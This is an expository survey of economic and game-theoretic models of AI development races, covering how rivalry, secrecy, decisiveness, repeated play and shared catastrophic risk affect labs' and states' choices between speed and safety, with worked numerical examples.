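Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the first formal model of an AI race along these lines in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. The risk then depends only on the winner's safety level, since its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

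A large μ means skill matters more than skipping precautions. At μ = 2, the gap in skill between the best and worst possible teams is twice what any team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the earlier notation, e = (W − L)/(W + D), so enmity is only 0.2 in the example with W = 1, L = −1 and D = 9.

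Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/μ. It also loses ε/n, because it runs an extra risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

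s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Safety therefore falls as enmity or the number of teams rises, and it increases with the importance of skill.

If each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risk, because they are unlikely to win safely.

If every team's capability is public, the winner's safety level depends on the capability gap Δ between the top two teams. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up must set its own safety at least Δ lower. Winning is then worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake if the leader's safety level is Δ/e or less. This limit is zero when the two teams are equally capable.

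At μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.2 | 0% | 12% | 10% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.2 | 0% | 10% | 22% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk or leaves it at zero. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but when teams know only their own capability and enmity is 0.2, it lowers the risk slightly, from 12 to 10 per cent. This happens because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

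A race is never more dangerous when teams don't know whether they are ahead, because a team could spoil a win it already had by taking more risks. The effect of knowing about each other's capabilities depends on the rivalry: two bitter rivals are safer if they keep their capabilities secret, but two mild ones are slightly safer if they reveal them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust between them. They add that bitter rivals might keep their progress to themselves, although they admit that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach.

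### When a small lead decides the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Their formula for a state's chance of winning, given its lead in score, is the same as Roussel and colleagues', with m, the decisiveness of the race, in place of 1/σ. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 55 per cent of the time at m = 2 and 88 per cent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the model becomes the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

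More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because the same cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also affects whether secrecy makes a race safer. When capabilities become public, a state that learns it is far behind competes less, but states that learn they are close together cut safety drastically. In an example with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge is safer than secrecy when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous above that.

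Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, perhaps hoping that the Americans would give up. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built faster. By 1961 the Americans had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had 4. South Africa, by contrast, assembled a nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 without setting off a race, because its rivals didn't know how far behind they were.

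These cases show how the mechanism could work, but they are weak evidence that it did. The missile race was largely a race to build more of a known weapon, which Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish from a race to invent a new one. They attribute the atomic bomb project's growing haste to rising decisiveness, because estimates of the uranium needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons in 1939–40 and had narrowed greatly by 1942. But the United States had entered the war by then, so enmity had risen too.

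The model can also treat the loser as dangerous, for instance because both states run risky tests during the race. The winner's precautions then account for a fraction γ of overall safety, and the loser's account for the rest. If enmity is 1 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, each chooses a level of safety proportional to γ. Moving from a race in which only the winner matters (γ = 1) to one in which both matter equally (γ = 0.5) therefore halves that level, unless it was already at the maximum. Each state's caution still slows it as much as before but now gives it only half as much protection.

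*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race in which each state chooses, in every period, whether to deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait and learn more. A state that is hopelessly behind gives up. A hostile state that is only somewhat behind may deploy early because it has no other way to win, and this can push the leader to take more risk too. A close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues find the opposite when capabilities are public, partly because states in their model compete in a single contest and can't wait until they understand the technology.

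In Stafford and colleagues' model, making a technology safer can also make the race more dangerous. In one example with low enmity and one state ahead, both states deploy the most powerful version available if each attempt carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster. Above about 20 per cent, neither deploys anything. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore remove the reason to wait and raise the overall chance of disaster. Further safety improvements would eventually lower that overall chance again.

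### The hurdle for a month of delay

Unlike these models, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) measures speed in months. It models three labs competing during an AI takeoff, which begins when an AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for research into more capable models, puts another 5 per cent into safety and uses the rest to serve customers. Its computing power doubles every six months whatever share it chooses. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

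A slower lab learns more about safety before it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months exposed to risk from the models it already has. Gan calls the net benefit the value of a month, V, which is how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, H. H is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole takeoff, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). If V is 1 per cent, an extra month lowers H by 0.01.

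Each lab's payoff is

exp(−H) · exp(−rT) · (B + pΠ)

The first factor is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. The second discounts the payoff at a monthly rate r over the T months the lab takes. B is what the lab's business is worth whether it wins or loses, Π is the commercial prize for leadership, and p is the lab's chance of winning it. Each month of head start multiplies the lab's odds against each rival by exp(κ), where κ measures how sensitive the contest is to speed. With Gan's value for κ, a lab a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third when all three are level.

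A lab accepts another month of delay only if V is large enough to make up for what the lab loses by waiting. Gan calls this minimum value the hurdle. If a common rule delays all N labs together, no lab's odds change, so the only loss is from discounting and the hurdle is r.

A racing lab that delays alone lowers the industry's hazard by V/N, because its own research accounts for only one Nth of the danger. All N labs enjoy that reduction, but the lab counts only its own benefit. In return it loses r to discounting and κ(N − 1)π/N to its rivals' improved odds, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The lab accepts the delay if V/N is at least as large as these two losses, which means that V must be at least

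Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan's baseline has N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The hurdle then divides as follows:

| Part of the racing hurdle | Formula | Per cent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality | (N − 1)r | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | κ(N − 1)π | 7.50 |
| Total | Nr + κ(N − 1)π | 8.25 |

Under a common rule, labs would keep delaying until an extra month cut the hazard by only 0.25 per cent, whereas a racing lab stops delaying when an extra month would still cut it by 33 times as much.

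### What a common rule would change

Gan compares the race with the common rule that would be best for the labs as a group, and with races that lack one of the two extra forces. The 37-month figure below comes from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
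| Racing without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The chance of survival multiplied by the discount for time is about 0.79 under the common rule and 0.24 in the race, so each lab's expected payoff is more than three times as high under the rule. A voluntary promise to follow the rule would still fail, because each lab could raise its own payoff by speeding up while the others kept their promise.

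Gan also reports a 4.1 per cent chance of catastrophe under a common rule when every lab spends 25 per cent of its compute on safety instead of 5. When racing labs have to spend that much on safety, they also raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of their compute, leaving less for customers, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6 per cent. Racing labs also speed up when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the reduction in risk in Gan's examples. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, this kind of reaction can cancel the whole reduction and leave the risk higher than before.

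How much of the danger comes from the contest depends on whether one removes the contest or the hazard externality first. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap between the race and the common rule, while removing it second closes only the last 39 per cent, for an average of 65 per cent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it adds behaves as if every reward for speed, including the prize, were three times as large.

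### More labs, and one careful lab

Adding labs raises the hurdle in Gan's model, because each lab counts a smaller share of the danger and has more rivals to take business from. The hurdle is 5 per cent a month with two labs and 10.6 per cent with four. With two labs, they put 11 per cent of their compute into capability research and face a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe. With four, they put in 95 per cent, which is all the compute they don't use for safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 81 per cent.

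In those figures, each extra lab makes every existing lab's research less dangerous, so the industry's hazard at a given speed stays the same. This isolates the effect on incentives but is unrealistic. If each lab's research instead stays just as dangerous, labs may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in all of Gan's examples with one to five labs.

Each new lab in Gan's model also brings its own computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among firms that each choose between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more firms moves resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring disaster. The direction of the effect is the same in both models.

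Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size, below which a firm can expect to gain by achieving AGI and above which firms race even though achieving it has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so the firm may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this reasoning to the extreme case, in which the shared catastrophe cancels out of the choice to race.

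Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on danger reverses when the market reaches the critical size. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, rather than simply restricting computing power.

The models disagree about how rivals respond when one firm slows down. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that credibly commits to moving more cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down as well. In Gan's model, the response to a small act of restraint depends on the number of labs, N, and the ratio of the prize to the value of a lab's other business, Π/B. Rivals slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. With two labs the threshold is zero, so each always follows the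 other's restraint. With five, the prize would have to be worth more than 15 times a lab's other business. Gan's three-lab baseline has a ratio of exactly 3, so a small act of restraint has no effect on rivals.

Larger restraint does have some effect at that ratio. If one of the three labs cuts its capability research to the 0.06 per cent that a common rule would require, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, only 27 per cent of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. The careful lab gives up nearly all its chance of the prize. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model the incentive to race remains.

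### Publishing every discovery

Gan finds one arrangement besides a common rule that removes both extra parts of the hurdle. In it, every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. A lab that does more research then brings forward its rivals' arrival as much as its own, so it can't gain a head start and the contest disappears. Its research also moves the shared frontier, so the danger it adds and the time it saves shrink in the same proportion, and the hazard externality disappears too. The hurdle falls to r, and the labs slow to the same pace as under a common rule.

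This is compatible with *Racing to the Precipice*, in which public knowledge of capabilities can increase the danger and two equally capable teams give up all safety. Those teams know how capable their rivals are but cannot use their rivals' work, so either can still pull ahead by cutting precautions. Gan's labs gain nothing by cutting precautions, because their rivals immediately get whatever they achieve.

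Real open-source releases are a poor approximation of this. A lab that publishes three months late has a three-month head start, and research that it keeps private gives it another reason to hurry. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who can read what domestic labs publish, and terrorists and criminals, who might misuse it. The model assumes that the commercial prize remains when every competitor has the same technology. The result shows why exclusive knowledge encourages speed, but it is a weak argument for releasing today's most powerful models.

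### Where the calibration fails

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chooses κ so that racing labs will spend exactly 50 per cent of their compute on capability research, which means the contest's 7.5 per cent a month is fitted to a race that Gan has already assumed. The model produces the outcomes under a common rule, 69 months and 5.8 per cent, but they depend on the same inputs. Gan describes all of these figures as illustrative, and reports using Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the simulation code, then checking the output.

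The common rule is also close to a halt, and the labs finish in 69 months only because their computing power keeps doubling. By then they have almost 2,900 times as much as at the start, so 0.06 per cent of it is more than three times what racing labs used for capability research in their first month. If computing power grew more slowly, labs following the same rule would take much longer to finish.

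For some inputs, such as a full-speed takeoff of less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs settle at 50 per cent. Packing the same danger into less time makes each month of exposure worse, so slowing down achieves less. If κ stays at 0.075, labs facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months put all 95 per cent of their available compute into capability research. Gan notes that the median forecasts in the AI Futures Project's model run from 9 to 18 months, so the calibration fails for part of that range.

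The claim that a contest is needed to explain why labs race also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent. At 10 per cent, a month of delay is worth only 0.63 per cent to labs that spend half their compute on capability research. It would have to be worth 0.75 per cent to offset discounting and the hazard externality, so labs would exceed that share even without a prize. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10 per cent, though Gan reasonably argues that a full-speed takeoff calls for a higher figure.

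The calibration also fails under either of two other conditions, both of which make delay less useful. The first is that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would still leave a chance of catastrophe above about 49 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in the baseline. The second is that more than about 79 per cent of the danger comes from using powerful models rather than from training stronger ones.

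The model still works if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the upper end of Amodei's range, but the contest matters less. A common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 per cent. Removing the contest first closes 69 per cent of the gap, but the contest's average share over the two orders of removal is 44 per cent, and the hazard externality accounts for the other 56 per cent. A policy aimed only at the prize would therefore achieve less than in the baseline.

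Even the common rule is not the best policy for society, because it maximises the labs' own payoffs. It leaves out the lives and property that a catastrophe would destroy outside the industry, and the benefits that customers would lose through delay. In Gan's model, the labs also choose one level of research for the entire takeoff, so they can't slow down on condition that their rivals do too, or speed up again when a rival breaks its word.

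## Restraint that depends on what rivals do over time

A lab that can watch its rivals can slow down for a few months, see whether they do the same, and speed up again if they don't. This changes what an actor gains by racing while its rival abstains. In the two-by-two table, the actor gets T and the game ends, but in a race that lasts for years, it gets T only until the rival notices and starts racing too, and then it gets R. The actor has to weigh that sequence against continued restraint.

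In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether companies that care only about profit could pace without government intervention, and they work out the conditions under which restraint prevails. They wrote the paper soon after Amodei called for pacing in September 2026.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Either firm can change speed at any moment and immediately sees what the other does. A firm's capability, A, is its total progress so far. The safety threshold, X, is the level of capability that safety research and institutions are ready for. It rises at a constant rate g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

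A disaster can happen only when the leading (more capable) firm is above the threshold. It can then strike at any moment, and would end both firms' profits for good. The hazard λ, the rate at which disasters arrive, depends only on how far the leading firm is above the threshold, so a second racer adds no danger.

Until a disaster, a firm's profit at each moment is

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

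A firm's profit therefore rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when both advance equally. The firms discount future profits at rate r. Pacing means advancing at speed g, exactly along the threshold.

Suppose that α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, and that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both firms race, their profits grow by a factor of 2.72 in each unit of time. If both pace, their profits grow by a factor of 1.65. For firms that start level on the threshold, each with a profit of 1, the payoffs from mutual pacing and a mutual race are

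C = 1/(r − g(α − β))

R = 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

C ≥ R if λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 here. Racing in every situation stops being an equilibrium at a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, which is 1.0 here. The payoffs below are for r = 3.

| Hazard | Equilibrium | Example | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing | λ = 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing | λ = 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
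| Above 1.0 | Only pacing | λ = 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

### Why low danger rules out restraint

At a hazard of 0.5, a firm has a 61 per cent chance of surviving one unit of time in a race. Racing is then worth 61 per cent of 2.72, or 1.65, the same as pacing. At any lower hazard, both firms prefer a mutual race to mutual pacing.

No promise or threat can change this, because either firm can secure at least R on its own. A firm that races forever is always at the front, so it faces the same danger as in a mutual race, and its rival can never get ahead. An agreement to pace forever would give it less than R.

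This danger is "low" only to the firms, which accept it because they count just their own lost profits. A hazard just below 0.5 means a nearly 40 per cent chance of disaster in each unit of time, and firms that race forever at a constant hazard are certain to meet a disaster eventually. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they gave some weight to society's losses.

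The result rules out permanent pacing, but not every form of restraint. Fudenberg and Koh prove that firms that start level at the threshold must race forever only if they also discount the future heavily enough. With these values of α and β, r + λ would have to exceed 5, but it is 3.3 in the example with λ = 0.3.

### Where racing and pacing are both possible

Between the cutoffs, both firms would rather pace, but each may still race because it expects the other to. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead, is at the threshold, and faces a rival that will race whatever happens. If the firm briefly slows to the threshold's pace, it avoids the hazard λ for that time but gives up progress at a rate of 1 − g, and each unit of progress is worth α to it. The firm therefore benefits from slowing down alone only if λ exceeds (1 − g)α.

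A joint slowdown costs each firm (1 − g)(α − β), which is less than slowing down alone, because each firm recovers some profit when its rival also loses progress. The difference between the two costs, (1 − g)β, is the width of the region where both outcomes are possible. Stronger competition widens that region by lowering its lower limit. If β rises from 1 to 1.5, pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 0.25 instead of 0.5, since a mutual race now brings each firm little extra profit. In Gan's model, by contrast, a bigger contest only makes labs move faster.

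Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the hazard grows with distance above the threshold and has the same effect on the value of racing as a constant hazard of 0.9. One firm is on the threshold with a small lead. If it races at once, its payoff is 0.3448 per unit of initial profit. If it slows until its rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing, it gets 0.3396. If the rival instead joins it in pacing, it gets about 0.370. Whether the leader slows down therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up, much as in a stag hunt.

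Above the upper cutoff, a firm whose lead is at the threshold gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. The rival therefore has no reason to believe the firm if it threatens to race in every situation.

### How the threat of a future race sustains pacing

A player using a "grim trigger" strategy cooperates until somebody breaks the agreement, then never cooperates again. In Fudenberg and Koh's version, both firms pace until either one departs from the agreed path, and then both race forever. This strategy sustains pacing if C is at least as large as R and the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff.

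The strategy works because the response is immediate. A firm that speeds up gains no head start, so it exchanges C for R and never gets the payoff from racing alone. The threat is also believable because, below the upper cutoff, racing is the best reply to a rival that races. If a firm could advance in secret, it would keep whatever lead it had built before its rival found out.

Under the grim trigger, if one firm sped up by mistake, both would race until a disaster, although both would prefer to go back to pacing. Fudenberg and Koh's other pacing strategy avoids this because it depends only on the firms' current positions. The firm that is behind always races to catch up. The leader decides whether to wait for it, and if it does, the two pace together once they are level on the threshold. A firm that has broken away can therefore restore pacing by waiting, as long as it hasn't gone too far.

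Cooperation that benefits the firms can still be dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the firms are patient enough (r + λ below α), there is an equilibrium between the cutoffs that gives both a higher payoff than pacing does. The firms take turns at risky development, and each tolerates the other's turn because its own will come. The threat of a future race can therefore enforce an agreement to take risks as well as one to avoid them.

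### Faster safety work, patience and a late start

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because pacing then costs the firms less growth. For a constant hazard of 0.3, with α and β as before, the outcome changes completely:

| Speed of safety progress (g) | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Equilibrium when λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Only racing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Racing and pacing |
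| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Only pacing |

The effect is weaker if the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, because faster safety progress then also keeps racing firms closer to the threshold, which makes a race less dangerous. Suppose the hazard is κ times that distance, and r = 3. Racing remains an equilibrium for κ up to about 7.5 when g = 0.5, and up to 4 even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm. Better safety research therefore makes pacing easier to agree on but doesn't guarantee agreement.

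Patience matters when the danger grows, because an impatient firm gives little weight to the high hazards it will face later. It has no effect on the cutoffs when the hazard is constant, since r does not appear in them. With κ = 4 and g = 0.5, a race is as unattractive to firms as one with a constant hazard of 0.64 if r = 3, 0.96 if r = 1.5, or 1.09 if r = 1.1. The last of these is past the upper cutoff. Investors who want quick returns would therefore make pacing harder to sustain.

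All this assumes that the firms start at or below the threshold. If capabilities are already well above it, the firms race under the pacing strategy. A pause would leave their existing systems just as dangerous until safety caught up, and profits would stop growing in the meantime. With a constant hazard of 0.8 and r = 3, evenly matched firms pause only if the threshold will rise to their level within about 0.1 units of time. In that time a race would have raised their profits by about 10 per cent.

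More patient firms wait longer, up to about 0.23 units at r = 1.5. Greater danger lengthens the wait only up to a point, because it also makes the pause more dangerous. At r = 3, the firms wait at most about 0.34 units under any constant hazard.

In the model, pacing is therefore more promising for firms that agree to it early than for firms that have already outrun their safety work. Many advocates of pacing fear that this has happened. The model's fixed rate of safety progress may be too pessimistic for such firms. If they moved their researchers to safety during a pause, the threshold would rise faster and the wait would be shorter. But the fixed rate may also be too optimistic, because Fudenberg and Koh let safety advance at the same rate even if nobody builds the frontier models that some safety researchers say they need to study.

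### When a firm cannot restart

An earlier model shows how much depends on whether firms can speed up again. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a firm that stops can never resume. It also assumes that only new development is dangerous, so the danger ends when both firms stop.

Suppose the profit formula is the same and the hazard rises as the technology advances. Both firms would prefer to stop together when the hazard reaches α − β, which is 1 in the example. But if one stopped there, the other would continue alone until the hazard reached α, which is 2, because it would keep the whole gain from pulling ahead. So both continue to 2.

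The firms do stop at 2 if each can see the other's decision immediately. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and will then prefer to stop too. The technology ends up more dangerous than either firm wanted because a firm that has stopped can't threaten to start again. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm can make that threat, so firms can pace as soon as it is in their joint interest.

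*Racing to Ruin* also considers a firm that suspects its rival would never stop. In a simplified version, the danger is so high that two firms that fully trusted each other would stop immediately. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. The chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small only when trust is high.

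### A near or distant finish

Neither of these models has a finish line, so there is always time to punish a rival. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies a race that one developer can win. A safe developer needs W rounds to finish. An unsafe one works s times as fast but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. Developers earn something each round, and whoever finishes first also takes a large prize.

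Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, in which developers do not reason ahead. Some developers always play safe, some never do, and others play safe in the first round and then copy their rival's previous move. In a population of 100, developers tend to copy those who earn more and occasionally try another strategy at random.

If the finish is near, the prize outweighs everything else. Let p be the chance of disaster for a developer that is always unsafe, and measure payoffs per round as shares of the prize divided by W. Two safe developers share the prize, so C = 0.5. An unsafe developer always beats a safe one, so T = s(1 − p) and S = 0. Two unsafe developers share what is left, so R is half of T. With s = 1.5, the outcome depends on p as follows:

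| Chance of disaster | Game | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Both developers prefer a mutual race | Unsafe development |
| 33% to 67% | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe development |
| 67% to 78% | Stag hunt | Unsafe development |
| Above 78% | Stag hunt | Safe development |

Han and colleagues derive the lines at 33 and 78 per cent, and the line at 67 per cent is where T equals C. When the risk is between 67 and 78 per cent, developers would keep playing safe once both were doing so, but each would first need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival will play safe. At a risk of 75 per cent, it needs to be 60 per cent confident. In Han and colleagues' example with that risk, 81 per cent of the population is unsafe, compared with almost nobody at a risk of 90 per cent.

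When the finish is near, conditional developers do no better than those who always play safe. They fall behind in the first round, and copying their rival afterwards only lets them match its speed. Han and colleagues conclude that a near finish calls for outside rewards or penalties. They also warn that regulation could do harm when the risk is below 33 per cent, but they base this only on the developers' payoffs.

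If the finish is a million rounds away, the prize is tiny compared with what developers earn along the way, and losing one round makes almost no difference. Conditional developers can then protect themselves from unsafe rivals while giving up little. In two examples with a 75 per cent risk, unsafe developers make up only 13 and 20 per cent of the population. Han and colleagues conclude that reciprocity is enough when the finish is distant, even if monitoring is weak.

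Weak monitoring here means that outsiders rarely discover unsafe work and reject the product. The conditional developers still copy their rival's last move accurately, so the result depends on rivals seeing what outsiders miss. The model also leaves out the shared hazard, because a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. A few laboratories with long-term plans may not behave like 100 developers who imitate success.

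Its point about timing doesn't depend on those details. A threat to retaliate later does little to deter an actor that expects to have won by then. Han and colleagues add that advertising AGI as imminent could speed up the race and weaken precautions. If they are right, a company that announces short timelines to argue for restraint may also give its rivals a reason to hurry.

### Successive choices by two countries

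RAND has modeled the same question for the United States and China. Abraham and colleagues begin with a prisoner's dilemma that both countries know will last a fixed number of rounds. Neither has a reason to hold back in the last round, so both will accelerate then regardless of what happened earlier. That removes any reason to hold back in the round before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both countries accelerate from the start.

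Restraint can survive if nobody knows when the game will end. Abraham and colleagues therefore give AGI a fixed chance of arriving in each round, and the game ends when it arrives. They also consider a grim trigger like Fudenberg and Koh's.

In the model's earlier example, with W = 10, L = 2, x = 0.25 and a shared cost of 1, a one-round head start is worth 2 if AGI arrives in that round and nothing if it doesn't. But breaking the agreement makes the shared cost certain, because both countries will now be accelerating whenever AGI arrives. Leaving aside what they earn before AGI arrives, breaking the agreement is worthwhile only if AGI has more than a 50 per cent chance of arriving within the round. If the countries chose only once, the same payoffs would create a prisoner's dilemma, with no chance of restraint. A round here is the time a rival takes to respond, so a slow response makes restraint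 harder.

Payoffs received before AGI arrives can reverse the advantage of a distant finish. Suppose AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, so that on average nine rounds pass without it. If a mutual race gives each country 0.2 more per round than mutual restraint, each gains 1.8 on average before AGI arrives, which is more than the shared loss of 1. Both countries then prefer to race. A distant finish helps only if restraint yields at least as much as racing in the meantime, or if the danger is large enough to make up the difference.

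Root is more pessimistic about repetition. Root starts with a single game that ends in mutual sabotage, then adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, followed by repeated play and then pre-emptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentives to compete and makes the situation less stable. Conditions for cooperation could appear only when Root includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

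This fits the lower cutoff in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, since repeated play can enforce restraint only between actors who fear the race enough to want restraint. The possibility of a pre-emptive strike also makes restraint harder to sustain. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can wait and see because a rival that breaks away can't stop them from racing after it. A state that might lose its data centres in the opening attack can't count on being able to do the same, so it may strike before it knows whether its rival would have kept its word.

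## The argument that a rival will build it anyway

In the models of repeated play, restraint works because each actor's conduct influences its rival's. People who defend building dangerous AI most often deny this influence. They argue that a rival will build it whatever anyone else does, so holding back only affects who builds it first.

Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "in the race to AGI, the free world's very survival will be at stake". According to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, collects the last three statements to dispute the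 view behind them.

These statements leave out most of the reasoning. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

- The rival is racing and will go on racing.
- A second racer adds little to the danger.
- Winning is much better than letting the rival win.
- The actor's own restraint would not change what the rival does.

### Why the size of the catastrophe drops out

An actor whose rival is sure to race has only two payoffs to compare, R if it races too and S if it abstains. In the formulas given earlier, both include the expected loss from a catastrophe, which is its size, D, multiplied by its chance (p2 with two racers, p1 with one). If the second racer adds no danger, p1 and p2 are the same number, p, and the two losses cancel. The difference then depends only on p and on W and L, the payoffs from winning and losing:

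R − S = (1 − p)(W − L)/2

If winning is worth 1 (W), losing is worth −1 (L) and the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, racing is better than abstaining by 0.8, however large the harm from a catastrophe (D). When D is 9, the actor gets −1.8 by racing and −2.6 by abstaining. When D is 999, it gets −199.8 by racing and −200.6 by abstaining.

Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone can therefore race without contradicting himself. He expects a terrible result, and abstaining would not make it less likely. The probability of a catastrophe still matters a little, because a catastrophe would also destroy the prize. At a risk of 90 per cent, racing is better than abstaining by only 0.1.

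### The suicide region

The finance researcher David Tan reaches a stronger conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He argues that two rational players will deploy AGI even when each expects to lose by it, and that this becomes more common as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

Each player can deploy at any time, and the first to do so ends the race. Let V be the value of an AGI that works, K the cost of deploying it and p the chance that it goes wrong. In the simplest case, the second player gets no share of V. The payoffs are then

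Deploying first: (1 − p)V − pD − K

Coming second: −pD

The expected loss, pD, is in both lines, so a player would rather be first whenever V is above K/(1 − p). But being first has a positive expected payoff only if V is above (K + pD)/(1 − p). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

Suppose that K = 1, D = 9 and p is 20 per cent. The region then runs from 1.25 to 3.5. If AGI is worth 2, the first player can expect −1.2 and the second −1.8, so each tries to be first. Raising D to 99 moves the top of the region to 26 and leaves the bottom where it was. (Tan's proof subtracts the two edges in the wrong order, but the conclusion is correct.)

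Tan infers that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alerts everyone to the danger, would not stop the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. A short policy version of the argument, published by the Lowy Institute, concludes that "the rational move is to ignore the risk".

That claim is stronger than the formulas support. In Tan's model, the size of the loss doesn't affect when players deploy, but its probability does. They deploy once the prize reaches K/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the loss. With K = 1, this threshold rises from 1.25 at a risk of 20 per cent to 2 at 50 per cent and 10 at 90 per cent. A warning shot that convinced players AGI was more likely to fail would therefore make them wait for a larger prize.

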